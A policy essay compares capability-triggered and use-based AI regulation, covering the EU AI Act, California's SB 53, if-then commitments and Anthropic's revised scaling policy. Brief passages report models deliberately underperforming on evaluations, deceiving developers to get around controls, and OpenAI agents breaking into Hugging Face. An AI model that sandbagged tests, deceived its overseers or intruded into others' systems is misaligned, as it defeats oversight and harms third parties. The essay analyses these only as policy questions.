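Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds partly because compute is hard to count. It is unclear, for example, whether a failed training run should count. Spending is hard to count too. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years, and uses them half the time for research and half to serve customers. If the law counts the full research share in the year of purchase, the company has spent $1.5 billion and is covered. If the law spreads the cost over five years, the chips add only $300 million a year, and the company may fall below the threshold.

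Accountants have long dealt with questions like this, and their rules change more slowly than training methods. Disputes would mostly affect companies near the $1 billion threshold, because the largest developers will probably spend far more than that.

A company could also try to evade the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries. American law already has ways to treat companies under common control as one, and SB 53 does this by counting affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. A large company that paid an independent start-up to train a model would be harder to deal with, because the two wouldn't be affiliates and the large company's revenue wouldn't count.

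Some companies would have to comply even though their work was harmless. A company might spend its $1.2 billion research budget on general-purpose models that turn out to be useful only for translation and office work. If compliance cost $6 million a year, that would be 0.5 percent of the budget, which seems tolerable. Having to get permission for each large training run could cost far more through delay alone.

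### A model trigger with company-wide duties

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a mixed design, in which a law would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, or had spent at least $100 million on compute to train one. The law would cover all of the company's risky activities, and its duties could include vetting staff, protecting secret training methods and checking how the company's weaker models might be combined with stronger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, but warn that it would keep some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

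SB 53 is nearly the reverse of this design. Its trigger includes a fact about the company, but the safety framework the law requires applies to the company's frontier models. The weaker model that knows about pathogens could therefore fall outside the framework, even at the largest developer. The mixed design would deal with that model better and would also cover the start-up with no revenue. Legislators could also cover the developer with many smaller models by applying the law to any company that met either the compute test or the spending test.

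### Acting early without naming the danger

An entity-based rule still regulates in anticipation, because it applies to companies whose models may never hurt anyone. But legislators don't have to say in advance which abilities are dangerous or how much compute produces them. They only have to expect that serious new dangers will tend to appear first at the companies doing the most research. That expectation is much easier to defend than a claim about models trained with 10^26 operations.

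It also fits the idea that early rules should produce knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to help governments and the public understand the risks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

SB 53 largely lets large developers decide which abilities are dangerous, but they must describe in their frameworks how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers know more about their models than legislators do and can revise the thresholds as they learn, but they also have a commercial reason to set them too high.

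Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, and the possibilities they list range from disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A large research budget is enough to justify making a company disclose what it has found and protect its secrets, but a decision to block a release should depend on evidence about the model itself.

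## Rules that change as evidence arrives

If a decision to block a model's release should depend on evidence about that model, legislators will have to write the law before they have the evidence. Collingridge advised people in this position to choose decisions whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct easily. The American guidelines on genetic engineering show why a rule needs its own procedure for change, since NIH took thirty months to relax a version it knew was too strict. Legislators can build such a procedure into a law in several ways.

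### Reports first, duties later

A legislature can require information now and postpone stricter duties until it knows whether they are needed. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, which should help legislators judge whether the law is too weak.

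A federal rule proposed during the Biden administration would have done something similar, requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule anyway after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The rule was easy to abolish because Congress had never voted for it.

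### Amendment, review and expiry

A law can let an agency change a threshold without going back to the legislature. SB 1047 did this for training compute but not for cost. Winter and Bullock point out that its $100 million cost threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model.

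That base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula it needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of SB 1047's compute threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the model would still have been exempt because it cost too little to train. The cost threshold therefore made the bill harder to correct. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added it to reassure start-ups.

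A power to amend rules is useful only if regulators use it. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold but had not done so by late July 2026. This power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Mandatory reviews are meant to stop officials from forgetting about a rule. As passed in 2024, the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. But the Commission can meet these duties by concluding that nothing needs to change, and AI can change a lot in the four years between full evaluations.

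An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators because the rule ends if they do nothing. This worked roughly as it should with Utah's 2024 law on generative AI, which made some businesses tell customers when they were dealing with a machine. The law was due to expire in May 2025, and that year legislators narrowed the duty and extended the law to July 2027.

Expiry dates often work less well in practice. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006, by which time investigators had come to rely on them. A useful federal rule might also lapse simply because Congress was stuck. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock.

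### Test sites with relaxed rules

Regulators can also relax the rules for a few companies and observe the results, which is often called a regulatory sandbox. Utah's 2024 law let the state set up sandboxes by agreement with companies. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic, a health start-up, to have AI renew certain prescriptions, with doctors checking the first 250 in each class of medicine. The AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Companies in them remain liable for any damage, but the authorities can't fine a company for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith.

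Sandboxes suit use-based rules, because a regulator can limit how many patients or job applicants an experiment affects and can end it if it harms them. They are much less suitable for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, since one failure could be catastrophic. The 2026 testing accidents also showed that developers can't always contain an experiment.

### The parts of an if-then rule

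Legislators pass an if-then rule now, but its duties start only when a stated condition is met. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to help develop the idea for AI companies. He explained it to policymakers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), using the example of chemical and biological weapons.

His condition is that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. The person would have a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

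Nobody can test this directly, because people would have to make real weapons. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, some with the model's help and some without. They could also have a human expert play the part of the model, find out where volunteers most need help, and turn those conversations into quick tests. Most testers in 2024 simply asked models questions about biology and chemistry. A poor score on an easy test is good evidence that a model can't do the harder task, but a good score doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests that the duties could start when a model seems close to meeting the condition, to leave some margin for error.

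Developers would run many of these tests themselves at first. He expected outside auditors to become important later, and regulation to follow once companies had learned which practices worked.

Once a model meets the condition, its developer may release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

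The proposal gives the least detail on how the duty ends. A developer can go ahead once its safeguards work, and an escape clause could release it from its commitments if a less careful rival is close to overtaking it. But the proposal has no procedure for dropping a condition that turns out not to matter. A law could include one, because the danger depends partly on things outside the model. For example, if every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders, a regulator might find that the same advice from a model had become much less dangerous.

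### What happened to the companies' commitments

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy changed what the company did. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's models would not have become so hard to trick into helping with weapons without something very like the policy. Many teams had to cooperate to achieve this, and a public goal gave them a reason to.

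The condition worked badly. Anthropic added stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and more than nine months later, despite a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) explains that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. The original plan assumed that a model would cross a clear line and that the company could then use the evidence to persuade governments to act.

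On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It said that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements by itself. Karnofsky, who led the change, adds that the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had reached the next level could have forced a very costly pause, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to say that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable decisions.

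Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has if-then commitments, but the conditions now depend more on other companies. Anthropic would delay developing its most capable models if it had a clear lead and couldn't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures and its own were worse. This second commitment wouldn't apply if even one of those competitors lacked strong measures. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it can change and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

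Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, noting that earlier versions of the policy already had an escape clause. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

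Anthropic's reasons support legislation more than they support abandoning conditions. A statute would also bind its American competitors, though not foreign ones. It could also prevent the company that a pause would hurt from deciding whether its own model meets the condition.

### Leicht's objections

In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht argues that if-then laws work very badly in practice, though they are elegant in theory, partly because nobody can write a good condition for triggering them. If the condition depends on an expert panel's judgement, companies can't tell when the law will apply to them. If it depends on specific tests, developers can train their models to get the desired result or make a capable model underperform.

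His other objection is that legislators want voters to see that they have dealt with a problem, and a law that does nothing for years earns them little credit. He accepts that if-then laws could work on subjects that get little public attention, where legislators mainly care about the outcome, but AI is no longer one of them.

Anthropic's experience largely supports the first objection. The company wrote its own condition and had full access to its own models, but still couldn't say whether the models had met it. The pressure came from the size of the consequence, however, which suggests a remedy. A company has a strong reason to dispute every test if failing would mean a pause that cost it billions, but much less reason if failing would only mean a security inspection. A legislature could therefore set several conditions, each triggering heavier duties than the last. Vague conditions would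 be tolerable for the lighter duties, and government testers could decide whether a model had met the conditions for the heavier ones, using tests the developer hadn't seen in advance.

This doesn't solve the problem of a model that deliberately does badly on tests, because it would fool government testers too. Somebody would also still have to decide when to block a release. Because the grey zone Anthropic describes is so wide, the law should specify whose position prevails when the evidence is unclear. For a very severe harm, it seems reasonable to make the developer keep its safeguards until the doubt is resolved, but harder to justify stopping its work for years.

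Karnofsky's 2024 reply to the political objection was that an if-then rule could appeal to both sides. People who expect dangerous abilities soon would expect the rule to require strong safeguards soon, while those who think such abilities are far off would expect it to require little more than testing. This is sensible, but so far Leicht has predicted events better. California and New York passed laws requiring developers to publish their safety policies, but Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that governments hadn't come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

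People may also ignore a condition when it is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, including one to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions, and that nobody paused. This could mean that people change the conditions whenever they are met, or that the conditions imagined for 2020 were poor ones. A good if-then law would need some way to tell which explanation is right.

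### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Conditions other than danger can also trigger a rule. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose "automatability triggers", under which a duty starts only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. They expect AI systems to become good at testing other models, watching for incidents and writing reports. Small companies would benefit most, since they find compliance costs harder to bear.

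They draft a clause for an imaginary law against exporting certain models without permission. The law would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated tool existed that could:

- tell whether the law covered a model, wrongly including no more than 1 percent and wrongly missing no more than 1 percent;
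- test a model for $10,000 or less, and be available to every company on fair terms;
- produce a summary that people could easily check.

The 1 percent limit on missed models would be very hard to verify. A tool that correctly identified 100 dangerous models in a row could still have a true miss rate as high as 3 percent. It would have to identify about 300 in a row for testers to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent, and there may not be that many dangerous models to test. The Secretary could use modified copies of a few models, but the copies might all fail to expose the same blind spots in the tool.

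O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the dangerous ability could arrive before the cheap tool, in which case the law would start too late. A deadline would limit this risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses start six months after it confirmed that supporting standards and guidance were ready, or by December 2027 at the latest. Legislators chose the fixed date instead, which gave companies more certainty.

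Delaying a rule until compliance costs fall seems better suited to use-based rules. Thousands of employers might have to write impact assessments for hiring tools, so waiting for software that halved the cost could save a lot of money. The harm from a short delay would be limited. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the cost of the paperwork is a poor guide to when the law should take effect.

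### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock would put off most of these choices. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy rules for now while preparing governments to regulate well if they have to. They start from the possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but governments need years to hire experts, set up secure ways to share information and learn to test models. A government that waits for clear evidence before starting will therefore be too late.

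They recommend reporting duties, outside audits, whistleblower protection, better security standards and much more money for government testing. American law shows why whistleblowers need more protection. SB 53 covers employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks, but an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might have no protection if the company hadn't broken any law.

The argument is strong because most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous. It is weaker on how much governments should spend. Winter and Bullock say governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital, because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify it. Almost any programme could pass that test, including two that conflict, so it doesn't help a government choose. Political capital is also scarce, and a legislator who spends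 it on hiring reform may have none left for a safety law.

They also consider whether officials would look for excuses to use new powers. They reply that collecting information and testing models gives officials little to abuse, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. This is mostly convincing. But they don't say what evidence should lead a government to move from preparing to acting, so the strategy still needs something like an if-then rule.

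### Rules become entrenched too

All these devices work only if people change a rule when the evidence changes, but people get used to rules and defend them, just as they do with technologies. Companies build departments to comply with them, and consultants sell advice about them. Even Anthropic's voluntary policy became hard to change. Karnofsky had always thought of it as a first version, and was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow". Yet Anthropic did replace it, and by July 2026 had revised the new version four times. A company can change its own policy far faster than a legislature can correct a law, whether the change corrects the policy or weakens it.

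Loosening a rule is often harder than tightening it. The European Commission can add a use to the AI Act's high-risk list if it finds the use as risky as those already there. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it won't reduce the overall level of protection. Officials also get blamed if they relax a rule shortly before an accident, while few people notice the useful product that a needless rule prevented.

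In other cases, rules are harder to tighten. Asbestos manufacturers, for example, fought the American ban in court. Once businesses depend on an AI model, they will oppose new limits on it too.

Legislators should therefore decide in advance whether each rule continues or expires if nobody acts. Reporting duties impose little burden and become more useful as records build up, so they should continue until someone repeals them. A power to block releases could do much more damage if it proved to be a mistake, so it should expire unless legislators renew it. The expiry date should fall well after the first results are due, so that legislators have new evidence when they vote on renewal.

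## How current laws combine the two triggers

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 was almost entirely use-based. It would have banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for a list of high-risk ones and required little or nothing of the rest. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. By the time the Act became law in 2024, it also had a chapter on general-purpose AI models, whose strictest duties depend on capability.

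### How the AI Act gained a second trigger

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, where he works, and other groups warned in August 2021 that the proposed AI Act did not address models that cut across the listed uses.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were slow to agree on a rule for general-purpose AI. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, produced a draft that dealt with it separately. Uuk considers this the first hint that general-purpose models needed their own rules, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the draft excluded them. France then proposed extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The Council agreed on a version of this on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The rule was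 still based on use, since a provider could avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

The European Parliament was working more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. Parliament dropped the idea, and in June it proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", an earlier name for much the same thing. These developers would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts.

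Technology companies resisted rules on the technology itself. *Byte by byte* (2023), an account by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory based partly on documents released by governments, reports that Microsoft and OpenAI asked for rules on applications instead. Google wanted to cover only the most capable models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. By the group's count, 185 of the 277 meetings about AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023 were with companies or trade associations.

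France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. On 10 November 2023, they and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and negotiations over the AI Act stalled. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Instead of binding rules, they proposed codes of conduct under which companies would publish technical data sheets about their models.

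Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call an unprecedented 36-hour marathon. All providers of general-purpose models would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most would also have to document their models and give information to companies building on them, though the deal exempted many open-source developers from these two duties. Only providers of the most capable models would have to test for and reduce serious risks. To identify these models, the negotiators discussed compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP before choosing 10^25. That range spans a factor of 100,000, which suggests that nobody had firm evidence for any particular number.

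France, Germany and Italy did get a code of practice, but the duties it covers are binding. Providers can show that they comply with those duties by following the code, which nearly a thousand participants helped to draft. It came out in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the big technology companies had largely prevented rules for foundation models, but the deal reached a few weeks later included such rules. The companies still got some of what they wanted. Microsoft had asked for an exemption for models not on the market, and the final Act exempts research and testing before release. Lawyers now disagree about whether that exemption covers the test accidents of 2026.

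### The newer rules took effect first

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition. It has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The European Union's older rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Parliament voted for the postponement on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start.

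The regulation's two main reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that national authorities were set up late. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still unfinished.

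Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, because there are none for general-purpose models either. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any and was relying on the code of practice instead. The code's drafters finished in under a year, but they had an easier job because they were writing for a few companies with similar products, while the high-risk standards have to work for exam marking, border control and credit scoring. Standards also have more legal force than the code, because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act.

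Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time. She thinks the Act will still demand too much of high-risk systems after the delay.

Supporters of the high-risk rules have a different reason to dislike the delay. It gives providers of hiring tools sixteen more months to launch products that the rules may never apply to, because the exemption for tools already on the market also covers new copies of the same version.

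### Frontier laws in three American states

California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws for developers of frontier models. All three use the 10^26 threshold and impose the heaviest duties on large developers.

| Law | Signed | In effect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
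| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In December 2026, only California's law is in effect. New York's was originally harsher. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it only after legislators agreed to change it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the changes cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the figures in the table. The state's financial regulator can still write more detailed rules.

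Illinois went further than the other two states by becoming the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states.

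The standard is weak in what it requires developers to report. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the definition of a critical safety incident, under which a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

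When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 didn't require a report, unless the agents had deceived the company in a way that met the law's condition on deception. A law meant to give early warning should require reports of near misses like this one.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed the best-known American use-based law in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it called for yearly impact assessments. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. xAI then challenged it in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

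Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May, so the original law never took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worries about overregulation, and mentions the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's postponement.

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The remaining provisions are mostly rights for the person affected.

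Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer must tell applicants if it uses automated technology that materially influences hiring. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and can't simply defer to the software.

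The new law also deals with the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in the Texas bill, HB 1709. It excludes advertising and any tool that only summarises or organises information for a human reader. A business could post a job advert on social media without taking on any duties under the law.

But nobody has to test the software for bias, whereas employers in New York City must. A rejected applicant will learn that a program ranked her, but not whether it tends to mark down people like her.

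Like Colorado, Illinois and California have rules on automated decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and has forbidden them to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. Both states' rules build on existing discrimination law, which may be one reason they have lasted better than Colorado's first attempt.

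### Federal commitments and bills

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

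The Accord has neither kind of trigger, because it applies to whoever signs it. A careless developer can avoid it by not signing.

Congress has considered overriding state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, including both capability-triggered and use-based laws. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In September 2025 Michael Baumgartner, a Republican member of the House, introduced a separate bill for a five-year pause.

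The same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal capability-triggered law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. A developer that released a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

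President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit can make legislators more cautious. California's SB 53 already allows the state to let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's rule.

### South Korea and China

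South Korea put both triggers into one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer AI for listed "high-impact" uses, including hiring, loans and medical devices, have duties such as human oversight and explanation. Separate safety duties cover advanced systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

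China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The rules have no compute threshold, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to these rules.

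### One model at three stages

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twenty times the EU threshold and twice California's. The company first uses the model only for its own research and programming. It then sells access through an interface, and later a second company builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants. The table shows which duties each law adds, assuming both companies do business in each place.

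| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Disputed | Published safety framework, regular summaries of internal risks, incident reports | None |
| Sold through an interface | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Transparency report with a summary of the risk assessments | None, if the developer doesn't offer the model for decisions about people |
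| Built into a hiring tool | High-risk duties for the tool, from 2 December 2027 | None, unless the developer substantially changes the model | Documentation for employers; notices, explanations and human review for applicants, from 1 January 2027 |

California's law is the clearest about the first stage, internal use. It requires a company's framework to cover the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send summaries to the state every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

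Whether the EU AI Act's model rules apply before release depends on what the company plans to do with the model. The European Commission counts the main training run as part of a model's life, so a company preparing a release should already be testing for risks. But an introductory passage in the Act says the rules shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that never meant to sell its model could try to rely on this passage, even if the model were extremely good at hacking.

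Colorado's law imposes no duties at the first two stages, which is reasonable for a law about unfair decisions. If the company used the model to rank its own job applicants, it would owe them notices and explanations like any other employer. It would have the same duties if the tool were built on a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, even though SB 53 wouldn't cover that model.

In December 2026, none of the three laws yet imposes a duty triggered by the last stage, the hiring use, although this is where an applicant could be denied a job. The laws currently require more of a company whose model might one day cause a disaster than of one whose tool is already rejecting applicants. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to hiring, as do narrower hiring rules in places such as New York City.

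### Why the capability rules are ahead

One explanation is that a few developers are easier to regulate than many deployers. The EU can supervise general-purpose models from a single office, which had more than 125 staff in July 2026, according to Uuk. It depends on authorities in 27 countries to supervise most high-risk systems, and some of those authorities weren't ready. A frontier developer also has lawyers and safety researchers, while a small employer may have nobody who can judge whether a hiring tool is fair.

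The rival explanation is that the capability rules passed because they require less. California provides good evidence for this. SB 1047 and SB 53 used the same compute threshold and would have covered much the same companies. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which could have blocked a release, and signed SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish and report. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. New York's governor insisted on lighter penalties before signing her state's bill.

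Colorado's history also supports this explanation. Its 2026 law requires less than the 2024 law it replaced, though both cover thousands of businesses. The number of companies covered stayed roughly the same in each state, so it can't explain why either changed course.

The penalties are more mixed. For the company in the example, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.05 percent of yearly revenue. The EU could fine it up to 3 percent of revenue, or $60 million, so the European capability rules aren't obviously lenient. Colorado's maximum is $20,000 per violation, and its consumer law generally counts each affected consumer as a separate violation. An employer that failed to notify four thousand applicants could in theory owe $80 million, though it would probably get a chance to correct the mistake first.

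The rival explanation fits Illinois less well, because the state's bill added yearly audits to California's design and still became law. But the audits don't start until 2028. Colorado also passed a demanding law with a distant start date, and legislators abandoned it as the date approached.

The two explanations are also connected, because a law's total cost depends on how many companies it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a notice requirement costs each of 20,000 employers $5,000, while a demanding safety law costs each of ten developers $6 million. The notice requirement costs $100 million in total, and the safety law costs $60 million. The employers are also spread across every legislator's district, so even a requirement that is cheap for each employer can meet wide opposition.

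The burden a law imposes seems to explain more of what happened within each American state, while the number of companies it covers seems to explain more of the difference in timing within the EU. Colorado will soon test these explanations. If its lighter law starts on time in January 2027 and employers comply, the first version probably demanded too much. If legislators postpone this one too, having thousands of deployers to regulate is probably an obstacle in itself.
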